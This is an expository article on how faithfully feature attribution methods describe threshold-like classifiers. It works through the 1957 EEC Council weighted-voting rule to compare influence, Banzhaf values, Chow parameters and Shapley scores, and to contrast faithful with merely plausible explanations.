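# How faithfully feature attribution scores describe threshold-like classifiers

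## Threshold-like classifiers and what a faithful score would report

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a number, called an attribution, that is meant to express how large a part the input plays in that output. People use these numbers when a model is too complicated to read directly. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list them among the common forms of after-the-fact explanation and warn that such explanations can mislead. How badly they mislead depends on the kind of model. A very common hard case is a model that adds up evidence and switches its answer when the total crosses a threshold.

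A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "accept" and "reject". Its features are the facts it receives about each application, such as income, age and number of missed payments. Most classifiers compute a continuous score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and compare it with a fixed cutoff to determine the class, which is called the label. In the notation of *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), the score for a case $x$ is $f(x)$, the cutoff is $T$, and the label is 1 when $f(x) \geq T$ and 0 otherwise.

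The simplest rule of this kind is a threshold function. Each feature $x_i$ takes the value 0 or 1 and has a weight $w_i$, and the rule outputs

$$1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \geq \theta, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\theta$ is the cutoff. The same object has turned up in several fields under different names. De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012), in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*, mention "halfspace" in machine learning, "threshold gate" and "perceptron" in complexity theory, and "weighted majority game" in the theory of voting. The voting name is the easiest to picture: the features are voters, the weights are the numbers of votes they hold, and a motion passes when the votes in favour reach the cutoff. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) extends the picture to any rule with two-valued inputs and a two-valued output,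 which one can read as an election between two candidates.

Several kinds of learned model are threshold functions or behave much like them. The perceptron is a threshold function whose weights are learned from data. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum (the log-odds) and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The conversion preserves order, so the probability reaches $T$ exactly when the weighted sum reaches $\log\frac{T}{1-T}$, which is zero when $T$ is one half. A neural network stacks such units. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) notes that two layers of weighted majority votes, arranged like an electoral college, amount to a two-layer neural network with on-off units. Real networks use smoother units, but these can become very steep. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives the same output to every case that ends at the same leaf, so the score of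 an ensemble that adds up many trees changes in steps. A network that has learned a logical rule well ("flag the payment if it is foreign and either large or late at night") produces outputs close to 0 or close to 1, with little in between.

The term "threshold-like classifier" covers all of these. Their output is nearly flat over large regions and then jumps. They are awkward for attribution because a feature may have no effect until another feature changes, and then determine the output on its own.

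### The six-voter example

The Treaty of Rome, signed on 25 March 1957, set up the European Economic Community, whose Council of Ministers took many of its decisions by weighted vote. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of 17. Article 148, as reproduced in *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* by CVCE, an archive of documents on European integration, required twelve votes whenever the treaty called for a prior proposal from the European Commission. As a threshold function, this rule has weights 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and cutoff 12.

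Luxembourg's vote can never change the result under this rule. It could do so only if the votes of the other members voting yes added up to exactly 11, one short of the 12 needed. But the other five members' weights are all even, so they can't add up to 11.

Luxembourg is therefore a null feature for the label, meaning its value never changes the output, whatever the other features are. Voting theorists call this a "null player". Many also call it a "dummy", though *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that in a yes-or-no game the strict definition of a dummy also covers a dictator. But the score is the vote total, and Luxembourg's vote always changes it by one.

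The textbook claim that Luxembourg had no power in the Council from 1958 to 1972 holds only under the pure twelve-vote rule, which is the rule in the six-voter example. As the 2018 article explains, decisions that did not require a Commission proposal needed both twelve votes and the support of at least four members under Article 148. Germany, France and Italy held twelve votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth. The weights changed when the Community grew. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* shows that from 1 January 1973 Luxembourg had two votes and each of the large members had ten.

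The weights alone reveal little about each country's power. If the cutoff drops from 12 to 11, Luxembourg gains power even though no weight has changed, because Germany, France and Belgium together hold ten votes and now need only one more. A rule with weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and cutoff 6 gives the same label as the original rule with cutoff 12 on all 64 combinations of votes, yet Luxembourg's weight is now zero. Anyone who reads importance off the weights will therefore give two different accounts of the same voting rule.

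### Three questions about dependence

Asking whether a classifier depends on a feature can mean at least three things: whether the feature can ever change the label, how often it does so, or whether it decided the case at hand. For Luxembourg the three answers agree, because its vote can never change the outcome. For every other voter they differ, as four possible votes show.

| Voters in favour | Total | Label | Voters who could change the label by switching alone |
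|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 12 | 1 | Germany, France, Italy |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Belgium | 12 | 1 | Germany, France, Netherlands, Belgium |
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Luxembourg | 11 | 0 | Italy, Belgium |
| All six | 17 | 1 | None |

The Netherlands can change the label, since its departure would defeat the motion in the second row, though not in the other three. Whether a feature can ever matter therefore depends on the whole rule. One example is enough to show that it can, but showing that it *never* can takes a proof, like the parity argument, or a check of every input.

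How often a feature matters depends on both the rule and how likely each input is. If all 64 combinations are equally likely, the probability that flipping one voter's vote changes the result is called that voter's influence. The frequencies would be different under the voting habits of actual governments, except for Luxembourg's, which would stay at zero.

Of the three questions, whether a feature decided one particular case is the hardest to pin down. In the last row everyone votes yes and no single switch would defeat the motion, so a test that flips one vote at a time credits nobody, which can't be a satisfactory account of why the motion passed. One solution is to allow another vote to change first. If France had voted no, the total would have been 13 and Germany's vote would have been decisive. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) builds scores on such contingencies.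 It contrasts them with the Shapley score, which is a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features and, according to the paper, has no causal meaning. Another solution is to look for groups of votes that guarantee the outcome. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat a set of features as a winning coalition if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the label, whatever the remaining features are. A feature is then important to the extent that such coalitions need it. With all six in favour, Germany, France and Italy form one such coalition, and Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium form another. Neither solution gives Luxembourg any credit.

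The same distinction applies to attributions. A local attribution describes the model's behaviour on one input, while a global attribution describes its behaviour over all inputs. Researchers often compute global attributions by averaging local ones, which can hide differences between inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), for example, averages signed local values over 2,000 held-out cases. To check how representative each average is, it reports the share of cases in which the feature's value has the majority sign.

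All three questions concern what the rule computes from its inputs, not how the inputs came about. The 2018 article on Luxembourg works through a case in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first settle a common position by majority and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Luxembourg is then no longer powerless. If Germany, France and Belgium are in favour and the Netherlands is against, Luxembourg determines where all five votes go. The Council's rule is unchanged, but Luxembourg's preference now affects the outcome through its neighbours' votes, and an attribution that holds those votes fixed will miss this effect. Dependence in this sense also has little to do with association in the data, since if Luxembourg always sided with the winners, its vote would predict every outcome without affecting any of them.

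### Explaining the score or explaining the label

In the second row of the table, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium carry the motion with exactly twelve votes. An attribution of the score would naturally credit them with 4, 4, 2 and 2. An attribution of the label would credit all four equally, because the motion fails if any one of them leaves. Both attributions are correct, because the score and the label are different outputs.

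Many models also have an output between the raw total and the label. Suppose a model turns the vote total $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-k(s-11.5)})$, where $k$ sets the steepness of the curve, and outputs the label 1 when the probability is at least one half. Its labels match the Council's decisions for every positive $k$. With $k = 1$, Luxembourg's yes raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.38 when the others hold ten votes, and from 0.62 to 0.82 when they hold twelve. Neither change crosses one half. With $k = 10$, the same yes moves the probability by less than 0.01. Luxembourg's yes always adds 1 to the total and never changes the label, but its effect on the probability ranges from almost 0 to about 0.23 (the maximum, at $k$ near 1.7), depending on a steepness that doesn't affect any decision.

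The same thing happens with realistic models. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares Shapley scores for three outputs of a linear model: the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision. For the log-odds, a feature's score depends on its own value, mean and coefficient. For the other two outputs, it also depends on the other features' values and the overall variance. The feature that ranks first for the probability may not rank first for the decision. When the variance is high, the probability and the decision give nearly the same scores, as one would expect if most probabilities are then close to 0 or 1. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the important features of a single tree-based model rank differently for the log-odds and the probability.

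In practice, attribution methods usually explain the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, define the output to be explained in multi-class problems as the logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts it into a probability. This choice is reasonable because, unlike a label, a logit has slopes to measure, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan is asking about the label. A positive number for Luxembourg is wrong as an explanation of the label but correct as an explanation of the total, so nobody can judge it without knowing which output the method explained. The 2026 evaluation of SHAP requires methods to explain the same quantity before they are compared, because otherwise a disagreement may reflect their different targets rather than their quality.

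### Faithful and plausible attributions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. For a classifier, "process" can mean simply what the model computes. An attribution is then faithful if it accurately describes that computation, even if the model is unreasonable or wrong about the world. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines plausibility independently of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

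A small positive score for Luxembourg is false as an account of the label, but it is very plausible because the country has the smallest weight and so gets the smallest share. This error has no consequences in the Council example, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this case, because nothing in it would make the judge suspicious.

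Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness, and neither does showing that they work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the model had used. Researchers instead use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. In November 2026, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as an open validation problem.

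Threshold functions avoid part of this difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because, if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. But we can fully understand a model with six voters and check an attribution against all 64 inputs. Some requirements are then beyond dispute. A faithful global attribution of the label gives Luxembourg zero. It gives Germany, France and Italy equal numbers, since swapping any two of them doesn't change the rule. It also gives the same numbers to the version with weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, because the labels are the same. This last requirement is close to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find in much existing work, that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. The requirement is reasonable for the label but would be a mistake for the score, because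 the two versions compute different totals.

It is less clear how large the scores for the other five members should be. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps, the usual display of attributions, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. The Council's rule violates it. With Germany and France in favour and Italy against, the Netherlands' vote changes the outcome only if Belgium votes yes. There is more than one defensible way to summarise both situations in a single number for the Netherlands. This is also a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. A method that gives Luxembourg a little credit is less wrong than one that ranks it above Belgium, and a method may do well on some inputs and badly on others.

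The methods in common use fall into three families. Game-theoretic methods treat features as players in a coalition and credit each with the change it makes by joining, averaged over many coalitions. Gradient methods measure how steeply the model's score rises or falls as each feature changes, either at the input or along a path leading to it. Perturbation methods replace or remove features and either record the effect on the output or fit a simple linear model to the results. Sarpong and Commey conclude that all of these methods rely on assumptions, since each requires choosing what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference case to compare with, or which nearby inputs to count. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features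 are ranked identically. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to those choices, so two conflicting rankings may each correctly answer a different question.

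## Measuring influence: how often a feature flips the label

Influence, the probability that flipping a feature changes the label, can be computed exactly for a small rule. For a rule $f$ with two-valued features, Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, write the influence of feature $i$ as

$$I_i(f) = \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x \oplus e_i)\right],$$

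where every input $x$ is equally likely and $x \oplus e_i$ is the same input with feature $i$ flipped.

In the six-voter example, the 64 inputs form 32 pairs that differ only in one country's vote, one pair for each setting of the other five votes. The country's influence is the share of pairs whose two labels differ. Germany's vote decides the label when the others have 8 to 11 votes in favour. Without Luxembourg, the others can reach 8 in three ways (France and Italy, or either of them with both the Netherlands and Belgium) and 10 in two ways (France and Italy with one of the two smaller countries). Luxembourg can vote either way in each of these five cases, which gives 10 of the 32 settings. The Netherlands' vote decides the label when the others have 10 or 11 votes in favour, which takes Belgium and two of the three large countries. There are three ways to choose those two, and Luxembourg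 can again vote either way, which gives 6 settings.

| Voter | Votes the others must have | Decisive settings | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France or Italy | 8 to 11 | 10 of 32 | 0.3125 |
| Netherlands or Belgium | 10 or 11 | 6 of 32 | 0.1875 |
| Luxembourg | exactly 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 |

The six influences add up to 42/32, or about 1.3, which is the average number of voters who could change the result by switching alone. They needn't add up to 1, because an input may have several decisive voters or none.

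Voting theorists know this count as the Banzhaf measure, after John Banzhaf, who argued in a 1965 law review article that weighted voting doesn't work. Strictly, the Banzhaf value is the average signed change in the output when a player joins a coalition, taken over all coalitions of the other players. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) discusses its relation to influence. When a yes vote can only help a motion, every change is 0 or 1 and the two measures agree. They differ for exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. Each flip changes the label, so both influences are 1, but the signed changes cancel, so both Banzhaf values are 0.

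### Why count flips?

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, looked for a measure that follows from a few basic requirements. Their setting is more general than voting, since a feature can have more than two possible values, which they call states, and the analyst may know the labels of only some cases and nothing about the rule that assigned them.

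One way to define an influence measure starts with three requirements from game theory. Symmetry means that renaming the features, or relabelling the states of a feature, leaves the scores unchanged. The dummy property means that a feature that never changes the label scores zero. Additivity means that if the outputs of two rules are added case by case, each feature's score for the combined rule is the sum of its scores for the two rules. Together, these requirements make every score zero.

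The Council can illustrate the proof. Let $c$ be Germany's score under a rule that passes a motion on exactly one pattern of votes. Swapping the labels "yes" and "no" for some of the countries turns any pattern into any other, so by symmetry $c$ is the same for all 64 patterns. If a rule passes a motion on exactly two patterns, which differ only in Germany's vote, then by additivity Germany's score is $2c$. But Germany's vote doesn't affect the outcome under this rule, so by the dummy property its score is 0, and $c = 0$. The real Council rule passes a motion on 14 patterns, so it is the sum of 14 single-pattern rules, and Germany's score is $14c = 0$. The same argument works for any feature of any rule.

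The Banzhaf value and the Shapley score both satisfy additivity without collapsing in this way, because neither treats yes and no as interchangeable. In the two-pattern rule, when Germany joins, it contributes +1 through one pattern and −1 through the other. These contributions cancel, but a count of flips has no signs, so it can't be additive.

Datta and colleagues replace additivity with a requirement they call disjoint union. Suppose an analyst keeps the accepted cases fixed and splits the rejected cases into two batches. A feature's score on the full dataset must then equal the sum of its scores on the accepted cases combined with each batch. The same must hold with accepted and rejected exchanged.

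This requirement lets one split any dataset into pairs of one accepted and one rejected case. If the two cases differ in some feature other than $i$, the pair contains no example of $i$ changing by itself, so $i$ is a dummy in that pair and scores zero. If they differ only in $i$, symmetry gives the pair the same score as every other such pair. Feature $i$'s total is therefore a constant times the number of accepted and rejected pairs that differ in $i$ alone. Up to that constant, the only measure that meets the three requirements is

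$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B} \ \sum_{b \,:\, (a_{-i},\,b) \in B} \left|v(a_{-i}, b) - v(a)\right|,$$

where $B$ is the dataset, $v$ gives the label, and $(a_{-i}, b)$ is case $a$ with feature $i$ changed to state $b$. The sum counts each pair from both ends, so Germany gets 20 rather than 10. Dividing by the 64 inputs gives 10/32 again.

When a feature has more than two states, the formula counts every alternative state that would change the label. A feature with 10 states can score up to 9 per case, while a yes-or-no feature can score at most 1. Anyone comparing age with gender on this measure should first divide each score by that feature's number of alternative states.

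Harder and colleagues derive the same measure from three requirements. A feature that alone determines the label must score 1, and a feature the rule ignores must score 0. A feature's score must also equal the average of its scores in the two rules obtained by fixing any other feature at 0 and at 1. Only influence meets all three. As an example of the third, Germany's influence is 8/16 when France votes yes and 2/16 when France votes no, and the average is 10/32. This average doesn't show that Germany is decisive four times as often when France votes yes.

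Two different sets of requirements lead to the same measure, which is a good reason to use influence to measure how often a feature matters. It is a weaker reason to use influence as a general measure of importance, because both sets assume that importance adds up evenly over cases. Someone who wants to know what decided a particular loan application has no reason to accept that assumption.

The flip count needs only a model's outputs, so Datta and colleagues could use it to study Google's advertising system from outside. They created twelve user profiles from two genders, three age groups and two languages, ran 1,200 simulated browsers, and collected 32,451 advertisements. Since the output was a set of advertisements, they measured the distance between sets instead of counting label changes. Language had the largest influence, at 0.141, against 0.124 for gender and 0.120 for age. The highest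 influence on a single advertisement was 0.167, for language on a Spanish advertisement that only Spanish-language browsers received. The average influence of language was 0.033. The Spanish advertisement shows that the measure can find an obvious dependence, and the researchers call their results illustrative rather than informative.

### Influence and weight

When each feature of a linear classifier is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a feature's influence is the probability that replacing its value with a fresh random one changes the label. Geometrically, influence adds up the volumes between parallel boundaries. Datta and colleagues prove that, in this setting, one feature has more influence than another exactly when its weight is larger in absolute value, as long as the cutoff leaves some inputs on each side. If the six governments could cast any fraction of their votes,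 Luxembourg would have some influence, because the others' total could then fall between 11 and 12.

A larger weight doesn't always give a feature more influence. Take a classifier with one feature $x$ between 0 and 1 that outputs 1 when $wx \geq q$. The influence of $x$ is $2\frac{q}{w}\left(1 - \frac{q}{w}\right)$, which is largest when $w = 2q$. With $q = 1$, raising the weight from 2 to 10 lowers the influence from 0.5 to 0.18, because the classifier now outputs 1 for nine inputs in ten and a random change to $x$ seldom flips the label.

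For yes-or-no features, by contrast, raising a feature's weight with the cutoff fixed never lowers its influence, because it only widens the range of the other features' totals at which the feature is decisive. Harder and colleagues prove that a feature with a larger weight never has less influence than one with a smaller weight, but the two may have equal influence. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) describes three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes and a cutoff of 51. Any two of them can pass a motion and none can do so alone, so all three have influence 1/2.

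A feature with a large weight can also have no influence. Keller and Klein give the rule that outputs 1 when $\frac{4}{5}x_1 + \frac{3}{5}x_2 > 0$, with each feature equal to 1 or −1. The first term is always larger in magnitude, so the output depends on $x_1$ alone, and the second feature has zero influence even though its weight is three quarters of the first one's.

In all these examples a few large weights dominate the total. When none does, influence is nearly proportional to weight. Bennett and colleagues express the condition as

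$$\frac{\max_j |w_j|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}} \leq \tau$$

for a small number $\tau$. If one scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1, there is a constant $c_\theta$, depending on the cutoff, for which the sum of $(I_i - c_\theta |w_i|)^2$ over all features is at most of order $\sqrt{\tau}$. The reason is that a sum of many small random terms follows roughly a bell curve. A feature is decisive when the others' total falls within a window just below the cutoff, and the width of this window is proportional to the feature's weight. If the window is narrow, the curve is almost flat across it, so doubling the width roughly doubles the probability.

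In the Council the ratio is $4/\sqrt{57}$, or about 0.53, which is far from small. If the Council instead had ten copies of each member and decided by simple majority, with 86 votes out of 170, the ratio would fall to about 0.17. The influences would then be about 13.4% for weight 4, 6.7% for weight 2 and 3.3% for weight 1, very nearly proportional to the weights.

The bound applies to all the features together, so a single small feature's influence can still be far out of proportion to its weight. If a hundred members have two votes each, one has a single vote and the cutoff is an even number, no weight dominates, but the member with one vote can never change the outcome, just as Luxembourg could not.

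### Chow parameters

If a rule is increasing, meaning that changing a vote from no to yes never turns a pass into a fail, a voter's influence is also the share of patterns that pass when it votes yes minus the share that pass when it votes no. Of the 32 patterns in which Germany votes yes, 12 pass, and of the 32 in which it votes no, 2 pass, so Germany's influence is 12/32 − 2/32 = 10/32. The two calculations agree because whenever flipping Germany's vote changes the result, the pattern that passes is the one in which Germany votes yes.

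This difference is one of the rule's Chow parameters, which Chao-Kong Chow studied in 1961. With features and labels coded as 1 and −1, they are the averages

$$\hat f(0) = \mathbf{E}[f(x)], \qquad \hat f(i) = \mathbf{E}[f(x)\,x_i] \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The Council's Chow parameters are −0.5625 for the rule as a whole, 0.3125 for each large member, 0.1875 each for the Netherlands and Belgium, and 0 for Luxembourg. If some weights are negative, influence equals the parameter's absolute value, as *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) notes. Coding the label as 0 or 1, as Keller and Klein do, halves the parameters.

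Chow proved that these $n+1$ numbers identify a threshold function uniquely among rules with two-valued features and a two-valued output. To prove this, let $s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n - \theta$, with $\theta$ chosen so that $s(x)$ is never zero, and let $f(x)$ be the sign of $s(x)$. For any other rule $g$, the product $g(x)s(x)$ is at most $|s(x)| = f(x)s(x)$, with equality only where $g$ agrees with $f$. The average of $g(x)s(x)$ is $w_1\hat g(1) + \dots + w_n\hat g(n) - \theta\,\hat g(0)$, which depends on $g$ only through its Chow parameters. If $g$ has the same Chow parameters as $f$, then $g(x)s(x)$ and $f(x)s(x)$ have the same average, so $g$ and $f$ agree on every input.

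A full list of influences, with their signs and the share of inputs accepted, therefore determines how a threshold function labels every input. This is only true if the classifier is a threshold function. De and colleagues point out that every parity function on two or more features (a rule that checks whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd) has Chow parameters that are all zero. The exact values also matter. They prove that a rule with nearly the same Chow parameters as a threshold function must give nearly the same labels, but their guarantee improves very slowly as the parameters get closer. They also show that the difference in labels can't be bounded by any fixed power of the distance between the parameters. Influences estimated from samples may therefore fit several noticeably different rules.

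### Estimating influence from samples

An exact count needs $2^{n-1}$ pairs of inputs for $n$ features, which is 32 for six features and more than 500 million for thirty. Bennett and colleagues note that the exact computation is #P-hard even for threshold functions, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient method. The computation is still manageable for some rules with a compact logical description. Harder and colleagues used software that counts the solutions of logical formulas to compute influence for a benchmark circuit with 1,072 variables in 230 milliseconds. A neural network seldom has such a description.

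The usual alternative is to run the model on $m$ random inputs, with and without the flip, and record the share of labels that change. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{I(1-I)/m}$, where $I$ is the true influence. For Germany, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.015. About 18,500 samples are enough to be 95% sure that the estimate for a given feature is off by less than 0.01, whatever its influence. This number doesn't depend on how many features the model has, which is why sampling works for large models.

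These errors are absolute, however, so they are of little use for a feature that rarely changes the label. If a feature has influence $I$, the probability that $m$ random flips all leave the label unchanged is $(1-I)^m$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $I \approx 3/m$, so if no flip changes the label, we can say with 95% confidence that the influence is below about $3/m$. After 1,000 flips without a change, this limit is about 0.3%.

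An influence below 0.3% must be zero for Luxembourg, because influence in a six-feature rule is always a multiple of 1/32. With $n$ features, the smallest nonzero influence is $1/2^{n-1}$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. Ruling it out by sampling takes about $3 \times 2^{n-1}$ flips, three times as many as checking every pair, so sampling is never an efficient way to prove that a feature is null.

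Random flips can fail to detect every feature that a rule depends on. If a rule outputs 1 only when all of its 20 features are 1, switching off any one of them changes the label when all are 1. But flipping a feature changes the label only when the other 19 are all 1, so each feature's influence is $2^{-19}$, or about two in a million. If an analyst tests each feature with 10,000 random flips, there is a 98% chance of seeing no change for a given feature and a 68% chance of seeing no change in any of the 200,000 flips. The most likely result is therefore a score of zero for all 20 features, which is the same score that a feature the rule ignores would get.

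The exact influence of $2^{-19}$ faithfully describes how often the feature matters, and only the estimate of zero is wrong. Rules that rarely accept always have small influences, because each decisive pair for a feature contains a different accepted input, so the influence can't be more than twice the acceptance rate. If a model flags one payment in 10,000 as fraudulent on uniformly random inputs, none of its features has an influence above 0.02%. Rescaling the influences to add up to 1 makes them easier to read but hides how often the features matter, because each feature gets 1/20 in both the 20-feature rule and a simple majority vote among 20 members.

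### Choosing the input distribution

So far we have assumed that every input is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines influence relative to an input distribution. A simple choice is the $p$-biased distribution, in which each feature is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. Germany's influence is then $p^2(1-p)^2 + 4p^3(1-p)$ and the Netherlands' is $3p^3(1-p)$. In the 20-feature rule, each feature's influence is $p^{19}$.

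| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.012 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| Netherlands | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each feature in the 20-feature rule | $10^{-19}$ | 0.000002 | 0.135 |

Germany has more than four times the Netherlands' influence when governments seldom vote yes, but less than one and a half times as much when they usually do. The features of the 20-feature rule are undetectable when $p$ is low, but a few hundred flips at $p = 0.9$ would almost certainly reveal each of them. An analyst who suspects a rule of this kind should therefore sample where the model often accepts.

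Germany has more influence than the Netherlands for every $p$ between 0 and 1, but the order can change when members vote yes with different probabilities. Suppose Germany and France always vote yes, Italy always votes no, and the other three vote at random. The motion then passes only if the Netherlands and Belgium both support it. Germany is decisive a quarter of the time and Italy three quarters of the time. The Netherlands is decisive half the time, twice as often as Germany, although it has half Germany's weight.

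Datta and colleagues weight each flip by the case it starts from, for example by how often that case appears in the data. The result measures how often a flip would change the label among cases that occur in practice, which is the relevant question for many purposes. But a feature can score zero only because the data contain no cases where flipping it would change the label. If Germany, France and Italy always vote together, the Netherlands never changes the result, even though the voting rule allows it to.

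Records of past decisions are even less informative. Because the three large members always vote together, the records contain no two cases that differ only in Germany's vote. The flip count over recorded cases is zero for Germany and for the other five members, even though the outcome depends on the votes. Running the rule on altered inputs gives Germany an influence of 3/8, because when all three large members support a motion, switching Germany's vote to no defeats it unless the Netherlands and Belgium both vote yes. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this problem with partial datasets and leave it to future work. They avoided it in the Google study by creating every profile themselves.

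If there is no good reason to prefer one value of $p$, one can average the influence over all values from 0 to 1. For increasing rules, this average is the Shapley score, as *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* proves.

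## Computing Shapley scores and choosing the value function

Averaging over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives Germany an influence of 14/60 and the Netherlands 9/60. Counting orders gives the same numbers. Suppose the six countries declare their support one after another, in random order, and call the country that brings the total to 12 pivotal. Of the 720 orders, Germany is pivotal in 168, the Netherlands in 108 and Luxembourg in none. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced this measure in 1954, and De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem*, call it the oldest power index and perhaps the best known.

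To apply the idea to a classifier, we need a value function $v$, which gives the worth of the model's output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. The Shapley score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change that $i$ makes by joining $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

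In the six-voter example, take the input where everyone votes yes, and count unknown votes as no. Then $v(S)$ is 1 if the countries in $S$ hold at least 12 votes, and 0 otherwise. A country changes $v$ only when it joins one of the coalitions below.

| Countries already in favour | Share of orders per coalition | Coalitions where Germany is decisive | Coalitions where the Netherlands is decisive |
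|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/60 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/60 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2/60 | 4 | 3 |

Germany's score is (1 + 5 + 8)/60 = 14/60 and the Netherlands' is (3 + 6)/60 = 9/60. Luxembourg is never decisive, so it scores 0.

Influence counts the same coalitions, 10 for Germany and 6 for the Netherlands, but gives each a weight of 1/32. The Shapley score gives each coalition size a total weight of 1/6 and divides it equally among the coalitions of that size. The other five countries form ten coalitions of three members and five of four, so each four-member coalition gets twice the weight of a three-member one. Half of the Netherlands' decisive coalitions have four members, compared with two fifths of Germany's. The ratio of Germany's score to the Netherlands' is therefore lower for the Shapley score (1.56) than for influence (1.67).

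A feature's influence and its Shapley score can differ enormously. For a rule that outputs 1 only when all 20 features are 1, each feature has an influence of about two in a million. At the all-ones input with an all-zeros baseline, each has a Shapley score of 1/20, because it comes last in 1/20 of the possible orders. Sampling a few hundred random orders would therefore detect every feature that random flips missed.

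### The axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley score is that no other score meets four requirements, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists. The dummy requirement is that a feature that never changes $v$ scores zero. Symmetry requires that two features that always make the same contribution get the same score. Efficiency requires that the scores add up to the full value to be shared out. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry here concerns only swapping features, unlike the symmetry in Datta and colleagues' proof. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) points out that the Banzhaf value meets every requirement except efficiency.

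The proof of uniqueness also provides a quick way to calculate. Take a value function that is 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Outsiders score zero by the dummy axiom, the members score the same by symmetry, and the scores add up to 1 by efficiency. Each of $k$ members therefore scores $1/k$. Every value function that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing functions, so linearity settles the rest. For the Council, with each country's initial standing for its vote, the sum is

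$$gfi + gfnb + ginb + finb - 3gfinb.$$

The first four terms represent the smallest groups that can pass a motion. When all five countries are in favour, all four groups are counted, and the last term corrects for this. Germany's score is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 3/5 = 14/60, and the Netherlands' is 3/4 − 3/5 = 9/60.

But the axioms constrain the scores only for a given $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models, because researchers have derived $v$ from a model in many ways and the resulting scores differ greatly.

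### Fixed baselines

The simplest choice is a single reference input $x'$. Unknown features take their values from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium carry the motion with exactly twelve votes. With an all-no baseline, each of them scores 1/4, because the motion passes only once all four have joined. Italy and Luxembourg score zero because they vote no in both the input and the baseline.

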